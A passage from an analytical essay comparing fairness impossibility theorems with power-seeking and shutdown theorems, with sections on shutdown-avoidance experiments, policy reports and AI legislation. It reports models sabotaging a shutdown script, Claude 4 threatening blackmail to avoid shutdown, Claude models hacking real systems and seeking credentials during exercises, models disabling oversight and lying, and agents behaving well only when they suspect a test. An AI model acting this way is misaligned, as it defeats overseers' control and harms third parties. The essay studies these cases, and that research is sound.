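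Tarsney expects the result to predict more when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, because being able to bring about almost anything is attractive under almost any goal. It predicts less when many agents hold each other in check and seeking power is risky.

Neither Gallow nor Tarsney argues that the goals of real AI systems are random. Tarsney explicitly leaves open the possibility that these systems will predictably have values that make them uninterested in power. Gallow assumes random goals for the sake of argument, and considers it a fair objection that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than something arbitrary. In a discussion of a draft, Gallow said that the place to object was the probability distribution over desires, and asked critics which distribution they would use instead. *Instrumental Divergence* ends with a call for empirical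 work on what AI systems will want.

### What developers do not know

Defenders of the worry can reply that developers do not know what goals their training produces. Tarsney gives this argument without fully endorsing it. High intelligence does not guarantee any particular goal, and before an agent acts in the real world, it is hard to be sure that training has given it the intended one. So if most goals make power useful, developers should not be *extremely* confident that a new agent won't seek it. In Tarsney's view, even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about.

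This is a good reason not to assume that training produces the right order 90 per cent of the time, but it does not justify putting the figure at 25 per cent, because not knowing which of the 24 orders training will produce does not make them equally likely. Treating the possibilities as equally likely also gives different figures depending on how they are described, as Thorstad's Dreamland example showed, even though the developer knows no more in one case than in another.

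Developers could try to measure the weights by training many agents, asking each one to shut down and recording how many comply. As with arrest records, the recorded rate can differ from the true one. Thorstad acknowledges that advanced systems are hard to interpret and that an agent with misaligned goals may have an incentive to hide them. If 20 of 100 agents would resist a real shutdown, but 15 of those suspect a test and comply, the developers will record a resistance rate of 5 per cent.

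The same problem affects Thorstad's own evidence. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that it can recognise a terrible plan, but much weaker evidence about what a more capable agent would do in pursuit of its own goal.

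### Where the fairness identity applies directly

Some safety problems have a base rate in the ordinary sense, and Chouldechova's identity applies to them directly. Suppose an AI company runs a detector that catches 90 per cent of requests for help with a crime and wrongly flags 1 per cent of legitimate requests. How often its flags are correct depends heavily on how common criminal requests are.

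| Out of 100,000 requests | Misuse is 1% | Misuse is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse flagged | 900 of 1,000 | 90 of 100 |
| Legitimate requests flagged | 990 of 99,000 | 999 of 99,900 |
| Share of flags that are right | 48% | 8% |

If the first column describes users of a free chatbot and the second describes business customers, the detector has error rate balance but not predictive parity. If a company suspended accounts after one flag, about half of its suspensions in the first group would be wrong, and 92 per cent in the second. To make flags equally reliable for both groups while still catching 90 per cent of misuse, the company would have to cut the false positive rate among business customers to about 0.1 per cent. If it can't improve the detector, it could use a stricter cut-off for business customers, but it would then miss more of their misuse.

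The same arithmetic applies to a monitor that watches AI agents for sabotage. If the error rates are the same and one action in 10,000 is sabotage, fewer than one alarm in 100 is genuine. Making the agents safer lowers this share further, so the people who check the alarms may come to ignore them.

A company can estimate this base rate more directly than anyone can estimate the weights on an agent's goals, but not by counting confirmed flags, since the misuse that the detector misses is absent from them. It can work backwards from the share of all requests that the detector flags:

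misuse rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (1 − false negative rate − false positive rate)

In the second column, the detector flags 1.089 per cent of requests, and the formula correctly gives a misuse rate of 0.1 per cent. But the company has to know the detector's error rates very precisely. If the detector flags the same share of requests but its false positive rate is actually 1.05 per cent instead of 1, the real misuse rate is about 0.04 per cent, less than half the company's estimate.

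## Which idealised assumptions strengthen a theorem and which weaken it

All the theorems discussed so far rest on assumptions that real systems do not meet. An unrealistic assumption can be a reason to discount a theorem, and people often cite it as one, but it can also make the theorem apply to more real cases. The effect depends on whom the assumption helps.

The clearest example of an assumption that strengthens a theorem comes from Kleinberg and colleagues, who assume that the designer of a risk score knows everyone's true risk. They write in their first footnote that this makes their limits "only stronger". Suppose one court knows defendants' ages and criminal records, and another knows only their ages. The first court can sort people in any way the second can by ignoring the records. So if no way of sorting by age and record passes every test, no way of sorting by age alone does either.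 The model also allows the designer to sort people at random or by group, so the theorem covers rules that do neither.

Requiring exact equality between groups weakens a fairness impossibility theorem. A court would require less, so a proof that nobody can achieve exact equality leaves open whether somebody can come close enough.

An idealised assumption strengthens an impossibility theorem when it makes the designer's task easier, because if a designer with impossible advantages still fails, real designers will fail too. An assumption that makes the task harder weakens the theorem. If the proof depends on an impossibly strict standard, for example, real designers may still meet a more realistic one.

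Some assumptions neither strengthen nor weaken a theorem. Kleinberg and colleagues assume nothing about how the outcomes in the data were produced, so their theorem holds whether the data record arrests or offences, and errors in the records do not weaken it.

| Assumption | Theorem | Effect on real cases |
|---|---|---|
| The designer knows everyone's true risk | Fairness | Strengthens: designers who know less fail too |
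| The groups' rates are exactly equal | Fairness | Weakens: near-equality may be possible |
| The recorded outcomes are the true ones | Fairness | Neither: the conflict concerns whatever the records count |
| The agent acts optimally | Power-seeking | Weakens: other agents may act differently |
| The world is finite and the agent sees all of it | Power-seeking | Weakens, by an unknown amount |
| Every shuffling of the rewards counts equally | Power-seeking | Neither: it defines "most" and gives no forecast |

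### Assumptions about what an agent does

The power-seeking theorem describes what a certain kind of optimal agent tends to do, rather than showing that any agent will fail at a task. It may therefore not apply to agents that aren't optimal, whereas a limit on the best possible result applies to every agent. If the shortest road between two towns is 300 kilometres long, no driver can get there in 200. But even if that road follows the coast, a driver without a map may go inland.

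An appendix to the 2021 paper gives an example in which a realistic agent tends to do the opposite of an optimal one. The agent first goes left or right. On the left, it can easily reach either of two end states. On the right there are three, but only one is easy to reach. Each of the others requires one particular action out of more than anyone could try. If the rewards are random, the best of the five end states is on the right 60 per cent of the time, so an optimal agent tends to go right. A realistic agent, which learns by trial and error, knows of only three end states. The best of those is on the left two times out of three, so this agent tends to go left. Turner and Tadepalli's later theorem doesn't assume optimality, but it does assume that the agent is retargetable, which is also a claim about how real agents behave.

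The assumption that the agent sees everything is just as hard to remove. An agent that doesn't know about an off switch can't plan around it, but one that is unsure of its surroundings might keep more options open. The theorem does not determine which effect is larger.

The model's agents have no drive to survive. This assumption strengthens the theorem, as the assumption of known risks does, because adding such a drive would only make shutdown avoidance more common.

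*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) examines the assumptions of a newer theorem by Thornley. In Thornley's model, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, make it less likely that the button will be pressed, or try to press it. Suppose staying on is worth 10 to the agent and shutdown is worth 4. If the agent leaves the button alone, the chance of shutdown is 50 per cent and its expected value is 7. If it interferes to stay on, the chance falls to 10 per cent and its expected value is 9.4. If it tries to press the button, the chance rises to 90 per cent and its expected value is 4.6. Thornley proves that, under six conditions, an agent that prefers what happens when it stays on will reliably interfere to stay on.

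Thorstad accepts five of the conditions for the sake of argument. The sixth is that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself. Thorstad objects that nobody in the model has asked the agent to shut down. A dog may want to eat something unpleasant but still drop it when its owner asks. A request to shut down is also evidence that carrying on could be disastrous. If the agent in the example values a disaster at −100, it does better to shut itself down once it thinks the chance of disaster is above about 5.5 per cent. An agent that respects people's wishes may also mind disobeying them, in which case it does not meet the sixth condition.

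Both replies assume an agent that shares people's concerns to some extent. An agent with very different goals might not see the disaster as a loss. Thorstad acknowledges that a defender could argue that training would produce such an agent, but points out that Thornley's proof does not include this separate argument.

Thorstad objects to the theorem of Krakovna and Kramár on similar grounds. They assume that training does not constrain an agent's goal in situations the training never covered. But a person who has learned not to steal garden snakes will not steal an albino snake just because it is unfamiliar, and current AI models also carry over much of what they learn to new cases, though imperfectly.

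### Caveats early and late

Kleinberg and colleagues stated the limits of their result from the start. Their paper contained the footnote about known risks, the theorem on approximate equality and a statement that they were not recommending a way to settle conflicts between definitions. The caveats on the power-seeking theorem came more gradually.

*Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, 2019), an early draft of the 2021 paper, concluded that far-sighted optimal policies are "malign" for most reinforcement learning agents acting in the real world. The draft acknowledged that its proofs covered only finite worlds without randomness, but Turner thought it reasonable to expect the main conclusions to hold more widely. The 2021 version dropped the word "malign" and added a warning that the results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

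In an online discussion, one critic argued that even this version did not reasonably explain where the theorems apply. The critic said they generally do not apply to environments with randomness and may fail where an agent can go in a cycle or reverse an action. The critic did not think the theorems were useless, but said readers had to master about 20 definitions to find out what they prove.

Randomness causes trouble because the theorem requires the larger set of futures to contain an exact relabelled copy of the smaller one. In Pac-Man, a player who immediately lets a ghost catch them is certain to end on one particular screen. If another ghost moves at random, no way of playing on makes any particular final screen certain, because the screen shows where the ghosts are. Relabelling the screens does not change their probabilities, so there is no exact copy and the theorem does not apply.

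Randomness can even reverse the tendency. Suppose that, in the example with four end states, the agent gets the end state it chooses beyond the hub only half the time, and each of the other two a quarter of the time. If the four rewards are 0, 6, 7 and 8, shutdown is best in 18 of the 24 ways of assigning them to the end states, whereas without the randomness staying on is best in 18. An agent with several acceptable outcomes prefers a certain one. Even when shutdown is worth only 6, the best gamble beyond the hub is worth 5.75. With rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 8, staying on is best in 18 of the assignments with or without the randomness, because the agent will take a risk to get the single excellent outcome.

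The critic also described an environment like a one-way street. A car can park at any of five places or drive on, but it can't go back, and the last place stands for shutdown. At the first place, driving on is best in 80 per cent of orders of preference, even though it gives up an option. Turner replied that the car ends up at the last place in only one order in five, and that the claim about shutdown concerns where agents end up. Both are right, because most agents give up options along the way and most also avoid the last place. Turner agreed that the paper should have stated the general condition that the two actions must lead to sets of end states with none in common.

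Turner conceded less on the wider complaint. Turner agreed that nobody should cite the paper as a formal proof of a core argument in AI alignment, but wrote that "at some point, you're hedging too much," and thought this no longer needed saying because the new version was much more careful than the old one.

Early caveats do not always prevent misreading. Kleinberg and colleagues included them, and the headline about inevitable bias still appeared. But anyone who doubted the headline could check it against two simple exceptions, perfect prediction and equal base rates. It is much harder to check whether the power-seeking theorem covers a given environment.

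### Turner's change of mind about optimality

Another researcher had earlier told Turner that thinking about optimal policies at all was a mistake. The researcher argued that the optimal policy for a human being would be the best possible arrangement of neurons for leaving descendants, which would probably include enormous knowledge at birth, and that we learn nothing useful from this about how people behave. Turner replied that developers do train agents with algorithms that provably converge to an optimal policy. Turner also defended simplified models in general, comparing the theorem to a physicist's calculation about a spherical cow, which can be refined later.

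The researcher answered that such proofs cover hardly any of the agents people build. The researcher also compared an optimal policy to a cheat sheet, rather than a simplified version of skill. A noughts and crosses player could look up the best move for every position or work it out, with the same results. The real world has too many possible situations for anyone to write such a cheat sheet, so an agent has to do something else.

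Turner later added a note to the exchange, saying that the researcher had been "very right" and that Turner had been "very wrong to disagree". Turner called the mistake a serious error that made Turner's work much less useful. Turner still thought that the theorems were interesting for understanding goals that an agent represents internally and uses in planning, but not for understanding optimal policies for a reward function.

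In a 2024 memo, Turner traced the mistake to the word "reward". Modern training methods use reward mainly to control how strongly each action changes the network, and in Turner's view this does not make reward the network's goal. A theorem about agents that maximise reward may therefore describe a goal that trained agents do not have. Turner called both power-seeking papers "irrelevant counting arguments" and regretted spending thousands of hours on them.

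One critic of the memo replied that people design reinforcement learning algorithms to maximise reward, even if the algorithms fall short. The critic argued that if an AI would be dangerous when its training works perfectly, flaws in the training are unlikely to make it safe while leaving it highly capable. On this view, assuming optimality is like assuming known risks in the fairness theorem, because it makes the developer's task easier and the developer still fails.

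That is a good argument about a very capable agent whose developers have chosen the wrong reward. It is weaker for shutdown, because accepting shutdown is not a small target like the Moon. An agent could accept it because it isn't capable enough to resist, or because it has learned to follow instructions. People have to study trained systems to find out whether imperfect training makes agents more likely or less likely to avoid shutdown.

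### Measurements of shutdown avoidance

Chouldechova's identity holds for any table of results, but the proof of the power-seeking theorem does not show that its conclusion holds for the systems people use. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that theories of this kind mainly concern reinforcement learning agents, and several recent studies have tested language models directly.

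Thorstad regards a 2026 study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues as the most comprehensive so far. They asked thirteen leading models to solve a series of maths problems, and partway through told them that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, found a way to keep answering problems in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when they said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

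Researchers at Google DeepMind then tried clearer instructions on three leading models. The models stopped resisting shutdown when they were told how to shut down, which was to keep requesting the next task. They also stopped resisting when they were told the reason, which was that the researchers were going to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system.

The follow-up fits the theorem's explanation badly, because an agent that stays on to keep its options open has more reason to resist permanent replacement than an unexplained interruption. A simpler explanation is that the models were trying to finish the problems, as instructed, and did not know that allowing shutdown took priority. Schlatter and colleagues used a single task and varied the instructions. To test the theorem's explanation, researchers would have to keep the instructions the same and vary the goal, then check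 whether agents avoid shutdown under most goals, and whether they do so more often when staying on leaves more outcomes open.

Another experiment comes closer to what the theorem describes. Claude 4, an AI model made by Anthropic, read fictional emails implying that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. These studies support the theorem's conclusion for some models in some situations, but they do not show that the models avoid shutdown for the reason the theorem gives. Thorstad also points out that none of the models in Schlatter's study was about to cause serious harm.

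In *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), a small language model chooses between the words KEEP and STOP in invented shutdown scenarios. The study counts choosing KEEP as avoiding shutdown but, with similar caution, does not take it as proof of a motive or aim of self-preservation.

*ShutdownMod* (2026) brings the measurements closer to ordinary use. It inserts a shutdown request in the middle of an agent's task and lets the agent check that the request is genuine before deciding what to do. The study covers seven models and uses logs from real software developers as well as standard benchmarks, which makes it harder for a model to recognise a familiar test. One reason agents gave for not complying was that they were putting the task first. This agrees with the simpler explanation of Schlatter's results, if the agents' stated reasons are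 the real ones.

### Reckless pursuit of a task

A model's stated reasons can be misleading, as Anthropic found when it investigated four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models had to find a hidden piece of information and were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew this explanation, saying it should not have drawn such strong conclusions from what the models said they believed.

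The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. To publish a malicious software package, the model needed an account on a public repository, which required an email address. It looked for payment credentials and cryptocurrency to buy a phone number so it could register an email address, and when that failed it found a free email service that the repository had not blocked. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. It said repeatedly that everything was simulated. But when Anthropic reran parts of the episode with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

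Anthropic attributes the incidents to biased reasoning about the evidence and to recklessness, meaning a willingness to continue a task even when this could do harm. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to conceal anything. An internal research model stopped its attack once it identified the target as real, although it usually continued when Anthropic reran the episode. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

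These incidents support neither the theorem nor its conclusion about shutdown. No one tried to switch the models off, and the attempt to abort a task is, if anything, evidence against that conclusion. Mythos 5's search for money and an account fits Bostrom's informal claim that resources help with many goals. But the model sought them for one assigned task, so the episode is not evidence about what agents would do under most goals. It is better evidence of a more ordinary danger, that a capable agent may do serious harm while pursuing the goal it was given.

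The incidents also show how much a model's behaviour depends on training. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic thinks changes to its training environments may explain the improvement, though it is cautious about how well the simulation predicts real-world behaviour. The power-seeking theorem cannot explain the difference, because its count of reward functions is the same for all three models.

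## How courts, regulators and governments have used the theorems

Courts and governments have to decide before researchers agree on how far a theorem applies to real systems. Different views of the fairness theorems lead to different advice. If no score can pass every test, an agency should choose a test openly and defend the choice. If allowing small margins removes most of the conflict, the agency should set the margins. If the formal model leaves out what matters, the agency should start, as Green does, with how a high score affects people. Officials have mostly fallen short of all three, and alignment theorems have influenced the law even less than the fairness theorems have.

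### COMPAS in Wisconsin

The best-known American ruling on COMPAS, *State v. Loomis*, came before the theorems. A Wisconsin court sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in a case about a drive-by shooting, relying partly on a COMPAS score. Reutter reports in *Study Indicates Racial Bias Skews Criminality Risk Assessment Tool* that Loomis challenged the sentence because Northpointe kept its calculations secret and because the tool took his gender into account. The state replied that evidence assesses risk better than intuition alone. Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled against Loomis in July 2016, about two months before Kleinberg and colleagues released their paper. The US Supreme Court declined to review the case in June 2017, when both theorems were public, but declining review is not a ruling on the merits.

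Loomis complained about gender, not race, but his complaint is a simple case of the conflict that the theorems describe. Suppose that among people with the same criminal record, 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women reoffend. A tool that ignores gender gives all 200 people a score of 40 per cent. Men and women who reoffend then have the same average score, as do men and women who do not, but the score is too low for men and too high for women. A tool that uses gender gives the men 50 per cent and the women 30 per cent. These scores are calibrated, but men who do not reoffend now get higher scores than women who do not.

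Loomis's objection favours a tool that ignores gender, but the court accepted one that uses it because using gender made the predictions more accurate. In effect the court chose calibration over balance, though it treated the question as one of accuracy rather than a choice between two kinds of fairness.

The court did limit how judges may use the scores. A score may not determine the sentence, and judges must receive written warnings with it. One warning is that some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS classifies too many minority offenders as higher-risk. This warning reflects findings like ProPublica's. It omits the fact that any label that is equally predictive for each group will have unequal error rates when base rates differ, a result nobody had yet proved for tools of this kind.

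In January 2017 the Wisconsin State Public Defender, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, told its lawyers about the theorems. Its notice, *Bias in criminal risk scores is mathematically inevitable, researchers say*, takes its title from a ProPublica headline. The notice summarizes the researchers' findings accurately and presents the research as support for "a racial bias challenge to COMPAS".

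The research helps defence lawyers because the state can no longer cite the label's equal predictive value across groups as evidence that its errors fall equally. When base rates differ, equal predictive value rules out equal error rates. But the theorem also helps the state. A claim of racial discrimination under the US Constitution generally requires proof of a discriminatory purpose, not just an unequal effect. If any equally predictive tool would produce the gap in error rates, whatever its makers intended, the gap is poor evidence of their intentions. The state could also argue that a judge working without the tool would face the same conflict.

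A challenge to the data might therefore be stronger. Reutter quotes the researcher Laurel Eckhouse, who argued that the records behind these tools come from a system in which race affects the chance of arrest "even for people who behave identically". The theorems take the recorded outcomes as given, so they cannot be used to answer this objection.

The theorems are also relevant to what a defendant should be able to see. Reutter quotes the law professor Christopher Slobogin, who thinks courts should not allow a risk assessment unless both parties get all the data that go into it. That would let a defendant find a mistake in their own record, but it would not reveal which fairness test the tool fails, since that depends on what happened to thousands of other people. ProPublica calculated the error rates without knowing the formula, by comparing scores with later arrests. To make the choice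 between tests visible, a court would need to publish those outcomes.

The tests are easily confused when the research reaches the courts. One person who commented on the public defender's notice wrongly thought the new research had shown COMPAS to be less than 60 per cent accurate for minority defendants. In ProPublica's table, 63 per cent of the higher-risk labels given to Black defendants were correct. Reutter, writing for a legal magazine, reports that 44.8 per cent of Black defendants were labelled high risk but did not reoffend. The true figure is 22 per cent. Among Black defendants who did not reoffend, 44.8 per cent had been given that label. Reutter also gives the false negative rate for Black defendants as 20 per cent instead of 28.

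Broward County, where the dispute began, made no changes. So the theorems did not lead officials in either place to say which errors they would accept.

### Standards and audit laws

Rules written since 2016 give some idea of whether the theorems have made people state their values openly, which was the hope expressed in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*.

ISO/IEC TR 24027, a 2021 technical report on bias in AI from two international standards bodies, describes several fairness measures, including equal error rates and equal selection rates. Technical reports provide information and set no requirements, so an organisation that consults this one still has to choose a measure and does not have to explain its choice.

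New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, specifies a measure. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's *impact ratio*, which is its selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 30 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8, but the law sets no minimum ratio that a tool must meet.

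This measure avoids the conflict between Northpointe and ProPublica because it does not depend on whether the people selected can do the job. For the same reason, it does not show how many qualified people the tool rejects. Suppose 50 of the 100 men and 50 of the 100 women are qualified, and the tool selects 30 men and 24 women. If everyone it selects is qualified, it misses 40 per cent of the qualified men and 52 per cent of the qualified women. If only 12 of the 24 women are qualified, it misses 76 per cent of the qualified women, but the published ratio is still 0.8.

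The city had a practical reason to choose selection rates, which an auditor can calculate immediately. Error rates require knowing how rejected applicants would have performed, and employers never find out. But the audit relies on a single ratio, and Matsui Smola and Smola proved that even a long checklist cannot certify that a model is fair.

Most employers have not published even this much. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audits from 18, or fewer than 5 per cent. Employers have a lot of discretion in deciding whether the law covers the way they use a tool, so a job applicant cannot tell whether an employer without a published audit has no such tool, believes the law does not apply or is ignoring it.

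The theorems imply that somebody has to choose a measure of fairness, but not that the choice will be public or that an elected body will make it. The standards bodies left the choice to organisations. New York chose a measure in advance that left error rates out of the audit, and it let employers judge whether they needed an audit at all.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam came closer to an open choice. The city developed a model called Smart Check to identify welfare applications that officials should investigate for possible fraud or error. According to *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025), the developers tried to make the model fair by leaving out characteristics such as gender and nationality. They also concentrated on one of the many possible definitions of fairness, under which the burden of wrongful investigations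 is shared evenly between groups.

An early version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens. The developers reweighted the training data, which reduced the gap. But when the city tried the model on real applications in 2023, the model wrongly flagged Dutch citizens more often than non-citizens, and women more often than men. The city abandoned the project.

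The theorems explain why the developers had to choose a measure, but not why the model failed by the one they chose, since a designer can satisfy any one test. The new applicants may have differed from those in the training data, or the failure may have been due to chance, which matters a great deal in a short trial. If two groups of equal size can each expect about 20 wrongful flags, a difference of six would be unremarkable, so a model that wrongly flags both groups equally often in the long run could easily appear biased against either one.

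The Amsterdam case is also evidence that choosing a fairness measure is not enough. The city chose one, tested its model and stopped when the results were bad. A city that chose the same measure, checked its model only on old data and announced that the model was fair would have had a worse system, even though its audit would have looked better.

### Both sets of results in the International AI Safety Reports

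Governments have read about the fairness theorems and the power-seeking results in the same documents. After a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government organised an international review of AI safety research, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with advisers nominated by some 30 countries. The review published its interim findings in May 2024 as *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio 2024). The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed in January 2025, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues 2026) updated it a year later.

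| Edition | Fairness theorems | Power-seeking results | Main limitation given for the power-seeking results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, May 2024 | It "may not be possible" to satisfy every aspect of fairness | Many idealised agents would hinder human control and seek power | Most of the research assumes a randomly chosen goal |
| *International AI Safety Report*, January 2025 | It "may be impossible" to satisfy all criteria | Most ways of generalising from training would lead to power-seeking | Key models wrongly treat all ways of generalising as equally likely |
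| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | Bias is outside the scope | Absent from the discussion of whether AI would undermine control | None needed |

The first two editions are cautious about both sets of results, but their "may" is misplaced for the fairness theorems, which hold whenever base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. Neither edition mentions these conditions when it introduces the impossibility, so an official could learn from them that complete fairness might be impossible, but not how to tell whether it is impossible in a particular programme. The 2025 edition comes close to the base-rate condition when it notes how hard it is to separate real differences between groups, such as in how common a disease is, from differences that perpetuate bias, but it does not connect this with the theorem.

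The interim report also uses some odd evidence. It supports the impossibility theorem with two studies of generative models, although a proof needs no such support. It then cites Green, Rodolfa and colleagues, and Bell and colleagues for research that found little conflict between fairness and accuracy. But Green argues for changing the decision and the society around it, which is not evidence that a designer can reduce disparities with little loss of accuracy. The interim report calls COMPAS a well-known case of an unfair model, and in the next sentence explains that the tool was biased by some measures and not by others.

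Both editions discuss Google's Gemini, which generated pictures of ethnically diverse German soldiers from the Second World War, as an example of fairness conflicting with accuracy. The theorems do not apply to this example, because an image generator does not estimate anyone's risk. They would apply if an employer used a general-purpose model to score job applicants.

The caution about power-seeking is better justified. Bengio describes the agents as idealised, notes that developers can influence a model's goals, and cites Gallow's finding that random goals do not lead to all of the behaviours people worry about. Bengio treats Krakovna and Kramár's theorem as weak support for expecting such behaviour in more realistic conditions. The 2025 edition adds that researchers do not yet have a good understanding of what an AI system's "goals" are and cannot observe them directly. It concludes that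 the mathematics does not directly imply that systems are likely to undermine human control.

Even so, readers could misunderstand what the mathematics covers. The interim report credits it with showing a tendency to accumulate resources and interfere with oversight, and cites six works together. One is the 2021 paper by Turner and colleagues, in which the claim about resources is only a conjecture and the model has no overseer. According to the 2025 edition, the core intuition is that an agent has a reason to escape an overseer's control because the overseer might interfere with its goal. That argument is sensible, but the 2021 theorem depends on the end states an agent can reach, not on anyone interfering with it.

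In 2026, Bengio and colleagues replaced the mathematics with experiments in the passage explaining why AI systems might act against their developers' intentions. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. In another, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it.

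This need not mean that the writers had rejected the theorems. The 2025 edition described relevant experiments on language models as only beginning to emerge, and suggested that they could help validate the mathematical models or cast doubt on them. A year later there were more experiments to report. The fairness theorems, by contrast, dropped out because the new edition covered only risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and left bias to other bodies.

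The worry about inevitability also came up on the advisory panel. Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's representative, put on record that the interim report's language might make the outlook seem bleak "no matter what steps are taken". The report's conclusion does include the sentence "Nothing about the future of AI is inevitable."

### Whether precaution needs a theorem

Thorstad doubts that the arguments about power-seeking are strong enough to justify how much people rely on them. Government institutes in Britain and the United States are among the organisations that have devoted significant resources to existential risks from AI, and power-seeking is one prominent reason for concern. If the leading arguments about power-seeking fail, policy has to that extent gone further than is justified.

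Thorstad examines a six-step argument from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The first three steps are that by 2070 it will be possible to build powerful AI agents, that there will be strong incentives to build them, and that aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. The other three are that some misaligned agents will seek power over people, that this power-seeking will grow until humanity has lost all power, and that the loss will be a catastrophe.

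Defenders often support the third and fourth steps by arguing that power is useful for many goals. Thorstad objects, as in the bank robbery example, that this does not show that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity. Thorstad thinks theorists turned to power-seeking theorems because informal arguments for that stronger claim had failed to persuade people, and that the theorems do not establish it either.

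A government could reply that it does not need a proof to take precautions. Bengio ends the interim report with an argument of this kind, which appeals to the precautionary principle and uses no theorem. He argues that AI's effects are likely to be profound and progress may stay rapid, so there is an urgent need to build consensus and to spend money on understanding and reducing the risks. The argument for precaution also does not require Carlsmith's six steps to be certain. Someone who gives each step an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, arrives at a 26 per cent chance of catastrophe. At 50 per cent for each step, the chance is still 1.6 per cent.

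This reply is convincing for some policies and not for others. Leaving aside attitudes to risk, a precaution is worth its cost if

probability of the harm × share of the harm it prevents × size of the harm > cost

Suppose the harm would amount to £100 billion. A testing programme that costs £10 million and prevents a tenth of the harm is worthwhile if the probability of the harm is above 0.1 per cent. A pause in development that costs £10 billion and prevents half of the harm is worthwhile only if the probability is above 20 per cent. A government could accept all of Thorstad's criticisms and still fund the tests, but it would need much better evidence to justify the pause. The required probabilities are much lower for human extinction because the harm is far larger, which is why people who expect the worst outcomes will support expensive measures on little evidence.

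Governments cannot get the probability of the harm from the power-seeking theorem. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting difficulty an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

### What laws and bills on AI control rest on

No known law is based on an alignment theorem, but lawmakers have addressed the concern behind the power-seeking theorem. According to *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026), the European Union's AI Act, California's SB-53 and version 2.0 of China's AI safety governance framework all explicitly include measuring and reducing the risk of losing control over AI.

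Researchers advising on how to measure this risk also start from behaviour. *A Behavioural Framework* compares AI systems with people who cause harm, and treats self-preservation and power-seeking as motives that testers can look for when a system's goals conflict with human intentions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends tracking warning signs such as resistance to shutdown and the ability to self-replicate. It also points out that people could lose control of AI because someone deliberately releases a highly autonomous system, which a theorem about an agent's own incentives does not cover.

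The major proposals before the US Congress in December 2026 take the same approach. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published that month in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three of them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and allow the government to block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

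None of these powers depends on what most reward functions would make an agent do. If evaluators find that a model resists shutdown, the regulator can block the model without knowing whether the resistance comes from a general tendency or from a fault in one company's training. If Thorstad and Turner are right that the theorem has little bearing on real systems, the case for testing those systems is just as strong.

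Bengio and colleagues report that models more often recognise when they are being tested, so tests could miss dangerous capabilities until people are already using the model. A regulator that relies on tests also has to decide how much resistance to shutdown is too much, and how many safe models it is willing to block to catch a dangerous one. This resembles the choice between false positives and false negatives in the COMPAS dispute, and companies may again end up making it. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of advanced AI. Of the three proposals in Congress, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Schiff's approval requirement would make the government decide what is safe enough.
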